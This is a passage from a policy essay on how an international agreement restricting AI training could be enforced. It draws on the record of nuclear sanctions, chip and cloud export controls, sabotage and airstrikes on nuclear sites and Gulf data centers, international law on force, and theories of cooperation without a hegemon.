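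The disagreement partly depends on which violator seems more likely. Someone who mainly fears a small hidden project will want the legal side to have as many chips as possible, while someone who thinks a major government may openly abandon the deal will want fewer chips in the world, even though hidden chips would then make up a larger share.

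## What sanctions can and cannot do

A regime that cannot rely on a large lead has to make the owner of a covert project stop. Under the MIRI draft, the response would start with diplomacy and sanctions. Sanctions may work by denying a project its supplies, by raising the cost to a country until its government changes policy, or by deterring governments that have not yet started a project.

### How often sanctions succeed

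The best-known count is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott. Its 1990 edition covers 115 cases since 1914. The authors rated each case from 1 to 4 on how far the sanctioning country got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed:

success score = policy result × contribution of sanctions.

A score of 9 or more counted as a success, and 40 cases, just over a third, met that standard. In the 2007 edition, sanctions succeeded in about half the cases with modest aims, but in only about 30% of those that sought a major change such as the surrender of territory.

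In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), the political scientist Robert Pape rechecked the 40 cases counted as successes and accepted only five, or 4% of all cases including the failures. He attributed 18 to military force, found that the target had conceded nothing in eight, and classed six as ordinary trade disputes. He could not determine what had happened in the other three.

Part of this disagreement is about definitions. Pape asked whether sanctions could succeed without force, while Hufbauer and his colleagues also counted successes to which sanctions contributed alongside other pressure. An AI regime would probably threaten force as well, so the higher figure is more relevant. But that figure is weak evidence of what sanctions would achieve if members were unwilling to fight.

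Both counts also cover only disputes already under way, so they miss governments that never took the forbidden step because they feared the response. Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) examined this effect for nuclear weapons, using statistics on countries from 1950 to 2000, a new list of American nonproliferation sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. It found that since the late 1970s, when laws passed by Congress made the American threat of sanctions credible, sanctions had failed to halt existing nuclear weapons programs but had deterred other states from starting them.

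Miller's dissertation, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, explains why sanctions seem to fail so often once they are imposed. The threat of sanctions deters states that depend on American trade or military support, because they have the most to lose. The states that still pursue nuclear weapons are mostly "rogue" states outside the American sphere of influence, which sanctions hurt less. Suppose 20 governments consider building a bomb, the threat deters 15, and sanctions later stop one of the other five. An analyst who looked only at imposed sanctions would report a success rate of 20%, although sanctions or the threat of them had deterred or stopped 16 of the 20 governments.

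The evidence for deterrence is indirect, because nobody can observe a program that a government decided not to start. More states joined the NPT in the same decades, which makes the effect of sanctions hard to isolate. Even so, Julia MacDonald, reviewing Miller's later book in an ISSF roundtable, found his emphasis on American sanctions convincing and well supported. His argument is also consistent with data on sanctions threats in other kinds of disputes, where targets often give way before any sanctions take effect. Threats and imposed sanctions both succeed more often when the costs to the target are severe and international institutions take part.

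### Three governments that went ahead

Libya, Iran and North Korea all pursued nuclear weapons technology despite the American threat, so they are cases in which deterrence had already failed.

| | Libya | Iran | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main measures | UN air and arms embargo from 1992, partial asset freeze from 1993, wider American sanctions | UN sanctions from 2006, European oil embargo and exclusion from bank networks in 2012 | UN sanctions from 2006, bans on most exports in 2016 and 2017 |
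| Economic damage | Moderate, since Europe kept buying oil | Oil exports fell by more than half from 2011 to 2013 | Exports to China fell by nearly 90% in 2018 |
| Program under sanctions | Bought centrifuges, then gave them up in 2003 | Grew, shrank under the 2015 deal, then grew again | Six nuclear tests by 2017 |
| First UN sanctions to first major limits | 11 years | 7 years | No lasting limits |

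Libya is the most successful case but also the hardest to interpret. The UN imposed its sanctions over the 1988 bombing of an American airliner above Lockerbie, Scotland, which killed 270 people. In 1999 the Libyan leader, Muammar Gaddafi, handed over two suspects and the UN suspended its sanctions, but he kept buying centrifuge technology from the Khan network. He gave up his nuclear program in December 2003, after secret talks with Britain and the United States, the invasion of Iraq and the seizure of centrifuge parts aboard the ship BBC China.

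American sanctions gave Gaddafi a reason to bargain, because he wanted foreign investment in Libya's oil industry. His weapons program had also made little progress, so he gave up less than a government with a working plant would have. In 2011 rebels overthrew and killed him with the help of NATO air power. North Korean officials have since cited Libya as a warning against disarming.

Iran's nuclear program grew from a few hundred centrifuges in 2006 to about 19,000 by 2013, even as sanctions tightened. The sanctions imposed in 2012 caused a recession and helped bring Iran to an interim deal in November 2013. Under the full 2015 agreement, Iran removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges and nearly all its enriched uranium in return for sanctions relief. The United States and its partners had also dropped their demand that Iran stop enriching uranium altogether, so pressure was only part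 of the reason for the deal.

The United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, although inspectors had found Iran in compliance. Iran began exceeding the agreement's limits a year later. According to the IAEA, by June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Iran's oil exports had also recovered by then, mostly through discounted sales to China.

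Britain, France and Germany then used a procedure in the 2015 deal that let any of them restore the UN sanctions within 30 days without risking a veto. The sanctions returned in late September 2025. Russia and China refused to recognize them, and Iran declared that a recent arrangement for resuming inspections was void. Iran's currency fell to record lows, and mass protests over the economy began in December. But Israel and the United States bombed Iran in June 2025 and attacked again in February 2026, so nobody can cleanly separate the effect of the restored sanctions from that of war.

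North Korea faced the harshest sanctions and conceded the least. UN resolutions in 2016 and 2017 banned it from selling coal, textiles and seafood abroad, which had brought in most of its export income, and capped its imports of refined fuel. North Korea still tested its most powerful bomb in September 2017. In 2019 its leader, Kim Jong Un, offered to close the Yongbyon complex if the UN lifted the main sanctions. President Donald Trump considered that too little, and the talks collapsed. The government regards the weapons as essential to its survival, and it can push much of the economic hardship onto a population that cannot vote it out.

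Enforcement also weakened. A UN panel of experts had tracked violations since 2009, but it closed at the end of April 2024 after Russia, which was buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine, vetoed its renewal. That October, eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to replace it. The team's first report, published in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. The team can publish intelligence from its members, but it has no UN mandate, and other states have no duty to cooperate with it. North Korea also gets income from theft, which trade bans do not prevent. The FBI blamed it for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025.

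Governments that give in to sanctions need to trust that they will receive the promised benefits. Miller (2019) recommends making relief prompt and meaningful, for example through government guarantees for exporters, and sometimes lifting sanctions unrelated to the nuclear dispute. An AI regime could offer to restore chip deliveries on a fixed date after a violator closed its project. But a government that had watched the United States abandon the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran might want the chips before it gave anything up.

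### What a regime could cut off

AI depends on a few foreign suppliers far more than centrifuges did, which makes denial more promising. The times below are rough judgments.

| Supply | Time until the cut matters | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models run by foreign companies | Minutes to days | Downloaded or stolen models |
| Foreign cloud computing | Days, once the provider identifies the customer | Front companies, the violator's own chips |
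| New AI chips | Months to years | Existing chips, smuggling, domestic production |
| High-bandwidth memory | Months, after stocks run out | Stockpiles, domestic memory makers |
| Chipmaking machines | Years | Machines already installed, domestic substitutes |

The fastest sanctions cut off services, such as foreign cloud computing, that a careful covert project would avoid anyway because the provider might notice what it was doing. Cutting off hosted models would still prevent the project from distilling them or using them for research.

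Cutting off chips takes longer to have an effect because a seller cannot recall chips it has delivered, and those chips may run for years. Stopping deliveries mainly prevents a project from growing. If a project with 10,000 H100s could not expand to 100,000 as planned, a training run of 5e26 FLOP would take four years instead of about five months. If training methods became three times as efficient each year and the team could apply each improvement during the run, it could reach the same result in about a year and a half without the extra chips.

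In December 2024 the United States restricted chipmaking machines and memory, which are further back in the supply chain, to delay China's development of advanced AI and its chip industry, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* explains that these controls can cover a machine with no American parts if its maker used certain American technology or software to produce it. The United States also added 140 companies and other organizations, most of them Chinese, to its list of restricted buyers.

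Chinese companies anticipated such controls and bought machines early. China accounted for nearly half of ASML's machine sales in the first half of 2024. China has never received ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, but SMIC used older equipment to make the advanced processor in a Huawei phone released in 2023. Cutting machine sales therefore limits the number and quality of chips China can make, but does not stop production. Each new round of controls also gives Chinese chipmakers more reason to replace foreign suppliers, which makes the next round less effective.

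A large country can retaliate against sanctions. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earth metals, which foreign manufacturers need for magnets, cars and weapons. That November China and the United States suspended some of their newest restrictions, including an American rule extending export controls to companies owned by restricted buyers. A regime that tried to punish China for a covert project would have to expect similar bargaining.

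### The American rule on overseas data centers

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Chinese companies rented more chips abroad as the United States tightened its limits on sales to China, and how demand moved to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, had earlier advised that its rules did not cover providing computing power as a service, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

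The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule in force since November 19, 2026, reverses that position. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to any data center in the world that they know will give "a significant volume of computing power" to a company with its headquarters, or a parent company, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists China, Iran, Libya and North Korea among these countries. Officials decide on applications case by case, and systems that recommend products or social media posts are exempt.

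A data center that begins serving such a company after receiving its chips also needs a license. Data centers already serving one have 90 days to get a license or face future export restrictions. The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk that buyers there will divert them. American companies are exempt if they report their shipments.

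National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold for a significant volume as 12 million units of "total processing performance". The unit is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value. At the H100's 16-bit speed of 990 trillion, the threshold equals

12,000,000 ÷ (990 × 16) ≈ 758 H100s.

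The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports a similar figure, about 750. Linked data centers count together, so splitting a training run among them does not avoid the limit.

The threshold would be much too high for a strict ban. A customer renting 750 H100s could perform nearly 1e25 FLOP in a year, almost ten times the MIRI draft's limit for a training run. The 90-day transition period is also generous, since a customer already renting 10,000 H100s could perform about 3e25 FLOP in that time. Those terms may suit a rule meant to slow an industry without suddenly closing data centers.

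Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that suppliers also need a license when someone uses the rented computing power to train or supply models for the restricted companies. But Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the new rule removes an earlier control on exporting model weights, part of a broader policy that the United States never enforced.

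Enforcement depends on data centers knowing who their customers are. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that operators may have to investigate their customers' customers, and that existing contracts may not give them the right to ask. The legal basis could also face a challenge. WilmerHale says the bureau had supported a bill in Congress, apparently assuming that it needed new authority to regulate remote access.

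The rule also threatens the countries where the data centers operate. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it may respond to governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, tighter chip controls or a lower status under American export rules. This fits Miller's account of deterrence, since Malaysia and Thailand depend on American chips and trade in a way that North Korea does not. In the week before the rule appeared, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. American threats are meant to produce this kind of cooperation, though the timing does not show that he was responding to one.

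A regime that controlled chips, memory and machines could make the same threat to almost every country. The main exception would be China, which has its own chip industry.

### Sanctions that take years, projects that take months

Even Iran, where economic pressure clearly mattered, took seven years from the first UN sanctions to accept major limits on its nuclear program. A project with the largest hidden stock in MIRI's range could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in four weeks. A government that expected superintelligence to bring a decisive advantage might also accept several years of recession, knowing that the sanctions would matter little if it succeeded.

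Economic pressure could still work against a slow project. A project facing a four-year run on 10,000 H100s would leave negotiators some time, and a government unsure of success might prefer a bargain to years of isolation. Members could gain more time by agreeing on the penalties in advance. The procedure that restored Iran's UN sanctions took only 30 days because the parties had negotiated it a decade earlier. Even 30 days may be slow for AI, since 1,000 H100s could reach the MIRI draft's training limit in that time.

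Supply controls avoid this delay only if they are in force before a project begins. If suppliers have refused unregistered buyers from the start, a covert project has to begin with whatever chips it could hide or smuggle. Once a project has enough chips, electricity and staff to train its model, stopping further deliveries no longer prevents the training.

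## Sabotage and military strikes

If sanctions come too late, a regime can still try to stop a covert project by damaging it. The MIRI draft calls this "Protective Actions". Scher and colleagues want airstrikes to be a last resort, narrowly targeted, and ended as soon as the threat is gone. They also want each action reviewed so that governments do not abuse the rule allowing it. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) cited a cyberattack on Iran and the airstrikes of June 2025 as precedents, but added that nobody yet seemed to know how effective the airstrikes had been.

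### From covert disruption to open attack

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a series of escalating attacks on a rival's AI project and bases a theory of deterrence between great powers on them. The table adapts these steps and adds how a project might recover from each.

| Step | What the attacker has to reach | How the project could recover |
|---|---|---|
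| Spying | Plans, messages and staff | Nothing to repair, but the attacker learns what to target |
| Covert sabotage | Training data, software or the unfinished model | Return to an earlier saved copy, once someone notices |
| Open cyberattack | Cooling, power or stored code | Repair the equipment and restore backups |
| Physical attack | Chips, buildings or power plants | Move to another site or get new chips |
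| Wider hostilities | Other things the government values | Endure the losses or give in |

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, so the owner might mistake sabotage for a fault, and the attacker would risk little diplomatic damage. But a government that blames bad luck for a failed run has no reason to fear another attack, so secret sabotage can delay a project without deterring the government from continuing it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also asks whether an attacker could sabotage the same project repeatedly, and whether slow-moving governments would develop the ability to carry out sabotage in time.

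The best target depends on which part of the project would be hardest to replace. Cutting the power stops every chip at once but leaves the chips intact, so work can resume after repairs. Destroying the building has a lasting effect mainly if the chips are still inside. Under a regime that controls new chips, the chips are probably the most valuable physical target, because the owner could not easily buy more.

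Attacks on staff would deprive a project of skills that attacks on equipment would leave intact, but a large country can train or recruit other researchers. Such attacks would also mean killing civilians, and researchers who feared assassination might be less willing to inform on a project. The project would keep any capability it already had unless every copy of the finished model were destroyed.

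### What attacks on nuclear programs achieved

Four attacks on nuclear programs provide most of the evidence on what sabotage and bombing can do.

| Attack | Damage | Estimated delay | Retaliation | Inspections afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran, about 2009–2010 | About 1,000 centrifuges | Disputed, from almost nothing to two years | Possibly cyberattacks in 2012 | Continued |
| Osirak, Iraq, 1981 | One unfinished reactor | Years for plutonium, but Iraq began a larger secret program | None at the time | Continued, but missed the secret work |
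| Al Kibar, Syria, 2007 | One nearly finished reactor | No known attempt to rebuild | None | One visit, then refusals |
| Iran, June 2025 | Three main nuclear sites | Early estimates from months to two years | Missiles at Israel and an American base | Barred from the bombed sites |

**Stuxnet** was malicious software that damaged centrifuges at Natanz while operators saw normal readings. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. IAEA records show that Iran stopped using about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges around the end of 2009, but do not give the reason. American officials told The New York Times in 2012 that the sabotage had set Iran back 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka's *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) found the evidence of damage circumstantial and suggested that the attack may even have helped Iran, partly by exposing weaknesses it could fix.

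Stuxnet also spread to about 100,000 computers, and security researchers found it in 2010. Two years later, hackers erased data on about 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco and disrupted the websites of American banks. American officials blamed Iran, but nobody has proved that these attacks were revenge for Stuxnet.

Israeli aircraft destroyed **Osirak**, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, on June 7, 1981, before Iraq had started it up. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which draws on Iraqi sources, concludes that Iraq had been drifting toward a weapons option but had no organized program to build a bomb. After the attack, Saddam Hussein approved one and gave it far more money and people. The strike closed off the plutonium route and forced Iraq onto a slower technical path, but it sped up the weapons effort as a whole.

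Defenders of the strike reply that Saddam might have used the reactor to make plutonium before the 1991 war stopped him. That would have been difficult while IAEA inspectors and French technicians were at the site, although he could have expelled them. Nobody can know what Iraq would have done without the attack, but a decade later a program that inspectors had not found had brought the country close to having material for a bomb.

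**Al Kibar** is the most successful of the four cases. Syria had a single reactor, needed foreign help to build it and is not known to have tried again. Israel did not publicly admit to the bombing until 2018, and Syria denied that the building had been a reactor. Their secrecy probably made it easier for President Bashar al-Assad not to retaliate. However, the strike did not remove Syria's hidden uranium, which inspectors reached only in 2026.

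**Iran** had a much larger program by June 2025, with trained staff, several plants and a large stock of enriched uranium. Israel began bombing on June 13 and killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists, and the United States struck Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan nine days later. President Trump claimed the attack had completely destroyed the program, according to Radio Farda's *آژانس*. A leaked early assessment by American military intelligence estimated a delay of a few months. The director of the CIA said Iran would need years to rebuild important facilities, and the Pentagon later estimated a delay of one to two years.

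The longer estimates look more accurate so far, at least for the known sites. On October 28, 2026, IAEA director general Rafael Grossi told the UN Security Council that the agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild any damaged facility since June 2025, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). But inspectors could not enter the facilities, and attackers hit nuclear sites again in the war that began on February 28, 2026, so the first strikes cannot be credited with the whole delay.

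Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles at Israel in June 2025, killing about 30 people, and attacked an American air base in Qatar. The 12-day war ended in a ceasefire that lasted eight months.

### How the strikes on Iran affected inspections

The bombing destroyed equipment that inspectors could count, and afterward they could not find much of what survived. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know how much of Iran's 60%-enriched uranium remained or where it was.

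Iran also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 12, 2025, but the attacks prevented agency inspectors from visiting it the next day as planned, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). Diplomats suspect that the plant is in a network of tunnels there. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026) reports that its exact location remains unconfirmed and that no inspector has ever seen it. None of this proves that Iran has moved material into a weapons program.

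Within weeks of the strikes, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Iran accused the agency of helping its attackers, an accusation that IAEA head Rafael Grossi rejected (Massoud, 2025, *UN nuclear chief says inspectors working in Iran*). A new inspection agreement in September 2025 was not implemented. Inspectors could still visit some undamaged sites in 2025, but since the second war began they have seen only the Bushehr power plant, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026.

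Two months later, Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out access to the bombed sites until the war had ended for good. He suspected the request for inspections was meant to find out how well American weapons had worked. An attacker could use an inspector's report on a bombed building to decide whether to bomb it again, but the suspicion was also a convenient excuse for refusing access.

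An AI regime would face the same problem on a larger scale. Its inspectors would normally work at many declared data centers, and a government might expel them from every one after an attack on its covert site. The regime would then have less information about thousands of legal chips, after destroying a smaller number of illegal ones.

### Attacks on data centers in the Gulf

On March 1, 2026, during Iran's retaliation for the American and Israeli attacks, drones struck two data centers in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon's cloud business, AWS. A third drone exploded near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. The Uptime Institute, which advises data center operators, called this the first confirmed military attack on a commercial cloud provider of that size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

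AWS divides each region into availability zones, groups of data centers with separate power and cooling, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. In the UAE, the strikes disabled two of the three zones at once. Water used to put out fires caused some of the damage. Several large banks, a ride-sharing company and payment firms reported disruptions.

Early reports described limited damage. WTOP News' *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) contrasted the local disruption with the worldwide failures that faulty software had caused. But in April AWS lost a second zone in Bahrain, which took the whole region offline. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that in September the company acknowledged it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or in one of the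 UAE zones.

Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted the Bahrain site because it hosted work for the American military. AWS declined to comment. The Guards' claim establishes a motive for that attack but does not show what was on the servers.

Most customers lost little data permanently. AWS urged them to move after the first strikes, and most had done so before the Bahrain region failed in April, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. A developer with a valuable AI model would have at least as much reason to keep a copy elsewhere, and might do so before any attack.

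The UAE has since begun revising its plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reports that the government will probably spread the later phases across the country and is considering underground buildings, blast-resistant concrete and air defenses. In April, Iran had published a video showing a map of the campus with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". G42, the company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned.

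Dispersing and burying data centers makes sense for a country under attack. But if governments everywhere did this in response to strikes, inspectors would find it harder to tell a protected civilian site from a covert project.

The attacks also show that members of a regime would risk strikes on their own data centers. They would own most of the world's large ones, and WTOP News notes that such buildings have guards and fences to keep out intruders but no defenses against missiles. A single authorized project would be especially exposed if it did all its work at one known facility.

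### Easier to damage, harder to eliminate

A typical data center is easier to attack than an enrichment plant. Iran built its Fordow enrichment plant under a mountain, where only the largest American bombs had much chance of reaching it, while relatively cheap drones disabled the Gulf data centers. AI accelerators also need constant power and cooling, and bombing them does not release radioactive material.

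However, a trained model can survive the destruction of its data center if developers keep a copy elsewhere. A leading open model has one terabyte of weights, which takes about 13 minutes to send over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. If developers also save a copy of an unfinished model to another site every hour, an attack destroys at most an hour of training progress.

After a strike, the developers would still need chips to continue. Suppose a project has 10,000 H100s split equally among ten sites and is halfway through a four-year run. If attackers destroy seven sites, the remaining 3,000 chips would take about six years and eight months to finish the second half, instead of two years. That delay of nearly five years would be a great success, but if the owner could replace the chips within three months, the delay would be three months at most. Strikes therefore work much better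 when combined with controls on the chip supply. Iraq faced few comparable supply controls when it restarted its nuclear program after the strike on Osirak.

An attack would also have to come before the training run was complete, because afterward the owner could use the finished model on a handful of surviving chips. A large hidden stock of chips could finish a run within weeks, so governments would have very little time to confirm their evidence, debate and act.

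Owners can also harden their sites by building them underground. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that burying a leading data center would take three to five times as long as building one above ground, and would raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Attackers could also sabotage the site during construction. But these estimates are for the world's largest supercomputers. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would fit into a much smaller space, and companies have already put ordinary data centers in old mines and Cold War bunkers. A covert project would more likely be this size, so the cost of digging might not deter it.

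### Civilian users of the same building

A cluster that trains a prohibited model may share its building with servers for banks, hospitals or government offices. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend placing large AI data centers far from cities and letting inspectors distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services. States that intend to comply might agree, but the owner of a covert project would have an incentive to keep it among civilian servers, because an attacker might hesitate to destroy a hospital's records along with the prohibited chips.

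The laws of war allow attacks only on military objectives, meaning things that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction brings a definite military advantage. The expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with that advantage. A data center that runs an army's software may qualify as a military objective, but it is much less clear that a company's training run would. Lawyers disagree about whether data counts as a civilian object, so it is uncertain how much weight an attacker must give to permanently destroying a bank's records. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions gives special protection to dams and nuclear power stations, but not to data centers.

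### The law on preventive force

A separate body of law determines whether a state may attack at all. The UN Charter prohibits the use of force against another state. The main exceptions are self-defense against an armed attack and action authorized by the Security Council. Many lawyers also accept self-defense against an attack that is about to happen. The traditional test for this, from a dispute between the United States and Britain over an 1837 incident, requires the need for self-defense to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means".

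A training run that might produce a dangerous system months later does not easily meet that test. Supporters of a strike could argue that the last chance to act comes before the danger, since nobody may be able to stop a superintelligence once it exists. A few lawyers have made similar arguments about nuclear weapons. The Security Council rejected this reasoning in 1981, when its members, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack on Osirak. It never condemned the bombing of Al Kibar, but Syria was hiding what had stood there.

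The MIRI draft proposes that members of an AI regime agree in advance not to obstruct attacks on violators. That agreement would not remove the rights of states that never joined. The UN Charter also takes precedence over other treaties, so members could not create a new exception to it. Security Council authorization would solve the legal problem, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto it. The council could therefore approve force against a small country far more easily than against the countries with the most chips.

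### Whether anyone would believe the threat

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, examines cases from 1941 to 2000 in which one state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. It compares them statistically with pairs of states where neither happened. Attacks and plans for attacks were more likely when the two states had fought before, when the country developing nuclear technology was highly autocratic, and when the two states' foreign policy interests diverged. States that felt threatened enough appeared willing to accept serious consequences.

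This supports the argument that existential fear would make an AI regime's threats credible. A leader who believes that a training run may kill everyone could accept even a serious risk of war. In simplified form, a strike is worth it when

fall in the risk of catastrophe > added risk of nuclear war × (harm of nuclear war ÷ harm of catastrophe).

Suppose a leader thinks a project has a 20% chance of causing human extinction, and that a strike would halve that chance but carry a 5% risk of nuclear war. If the leader considers nuclear war half as bad as extinction, the strike is justified because it reduces extinction risk by 10 percentage points and adds a risk equivalent to 2.5. A leader who puts the chance of extinction at 1% should not attack, because the strike would reduce that risk by only half a point.

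The project's owner does not have to share the other side's fear, but must believe it is real. Scher and colleagues want the possibility of force to be explicit partly because some governments may wrongly see superintelligence as beneficial. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) stresses that deterrence fails unless governments believe that going ahead carries a substantial risk of sabotage or military escalation. They may be hard to convince while leaders compete for AI investment and publicly disagree about the danger.

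The historical record is discouraging for military strikes on countries that already have nuclear weapons. Iraq, Syria and Iran had none when other states bombed their nuclear sites. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear program in the early 1960s but did not, and China tested a bomb in 1964. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered striking North Korea's nuclear complex at Yongbyon, but a war could have killed huge numbers of people in South Korea. Nobody has bombed North Korea's nuclear sites since its first nuclear test in 2006.

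Threatening or attacking a nuclear-armed state does not always provoke nuclear retaliation. After border clashes in 1969, Soviet officials hinted that they might attack China's nuclear facilities, and China soon agreed to talks, although it already had a small arsenal. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed Russian bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, and Russia replied with conventional attacks. But Ukraine was defending itself in a war Russia had started. A surprise strike on a data center in peacetime would be a much larger step, and the victim might fear that its nuclear forces were next.

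A training run also gives rivals no clear moment to act. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that deterrence needs red lines that others can monitor and understand, as well as the ability and will to carry out the threat. A nuclear test is unmistakable, but a government could claim that its training run was slightly below the limit or that the chips were doing something else. Its rivals would have to risk nuclear war on disputed evidence, without knowing whether a copy of the model was already stored elsewhere.

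The threat would be much more credible against a small state without nuclear weapons or a powerful protector, as the attacks on Iraq and Syria suggest. Against the United States, China or Russia, covert sabotage is more plausible than bombing because both sides can pretend that nothing happened. *Against racing to AGI* expects even working deterrence to be temporary as hardware and algorithms improve, but points out that an unrestrained race would also raise the risk of war.

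## Whether enforcement can work without one dominant state

Threats of force have little effect on the United States, China or Russia, and the first two have most of the world's AI chips. A hegemon, a single state strong enough to impose rules on all others, might solve this problem. No such state exists. The United States comes closest, but nuclear weapons protect China and Russia from it. Scholars of international relations have debated since the 1970s how much order is possible without a hegemon.

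### Hegemonic stability and Keohane's reply

The economist Charles Kindleberger started the debate with *The World in Depression* (1973). He argued that a stable world economy needs one country to do costly things for everyone's benefit, such as keeping its market open and lending in a crisis. In the 1930s, Britain could no longer afford to do this, and the United States could but declined.

Robert Gilpin, a political scientist, argued in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) that a dominant state writes rules that suit itself and enforces them while the benefits exceed the cost. In his account, other countries then catch up, enforcement becomes more expensive, and a challenger tries to change the rules, which in the past has usually meant a major war.

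Robert Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that institutions can sustain cooperation after a dominant state declines, although such a state makes them easier to set up. Institutions collect information about who is complying, make new agreements easier to negotiate and give each state a reason to protect its reputation. Keohane wrote mainly about trade, money and oil among rich allies, who expected to deal with each other for decades.

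A simple model shows why that expectation matters. Suppose two rivals each gain R a year while both keep an agreement, and P a year after it collapses. A state that cheats gains T in the first year, after which the agreement is over. Keeping it pays when

δ ≥ (T − R) ÷ (T − P),

where δ is the value a government places on next year's gains compared with this year's, from 0 to 1. If R is 3, P is 1 and T is 5, δ must be at least 0.5, which most governments would meet. If cheating brings 101, δ must be at least 0.98.

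The model also assumes that the other side can still retaliate. A government that expected superintelligence to give it decisive power would not fear retaliation and would have little reason to care about its reputation.

The result changes if leaders believe that an uncontrolled superintelligence would destroy its makers too. Then T is lower than R, and each government prefers to keep the agreement as long as it trusts the others to do the same. Institutions are good at providing that assurance. Whether the agreement holds therefore depends largely on how dangerous governments think the technology is. At a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump described AI, which he prefers to call superintelligence, as "almost completely good" apart from "some bad elements", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

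### Why the Baruch Plan failed

In 1946 the United States had the only atomic bombs and roughly half the world's industrial output, but could not get the Soviet Union to accept the Baruch Plan. The two governments disagreed on three main points.

Baruch wanted violators to face certain punishment that no power could veto in the Security Council. The Soviet Union was usually outvoted there and relied on its veto. Dean Acheson, whose committee had prepared an earlier version of the plan, thought the punishment clause would do nothing except give the Soviets a reason to refuse the plan. Great powers could punish each other only by going to war, whatever the voting rule.

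An international authority would have surveyed Soviet territory for uranium and run the dangerous plants itself. The Soviet government, which was secretly building its own bomb, saw this as foreign control of its industry. In 1947 it offered periodic inspections of declared facilities, but the United States considered them too weak.

The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over the order of steps, and each asked the other to accept the larger risk first. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted every state to destroy its bombs within three months of a ban taking effect.

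A UN commission approved the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it was never adopted. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Many historians doubt that Stalin would have accepted any version of the plan.

An AI agreement could ease the dispute over timing, because governments can hand over chips in stages. Each side might open a tenth of its data centers to inspectors and check the other's tenth before opening more. Trained models are harder to hand over in stages, because an owner can surrender one copy and keep another.

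### Joint pressure by the superpowers

The nonproliferation regime succeeded where the Baruch Plan had failed partly because the United States and the Soviet Union both came to want the number of nuclear states kept small. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman compare the regime to a cartel. Both superpowers benefited from this limit, so they worked together to pressure states that might build weapons and reward those that abstained. A government under pressure from one superpower could not easily turn to the other for protection.

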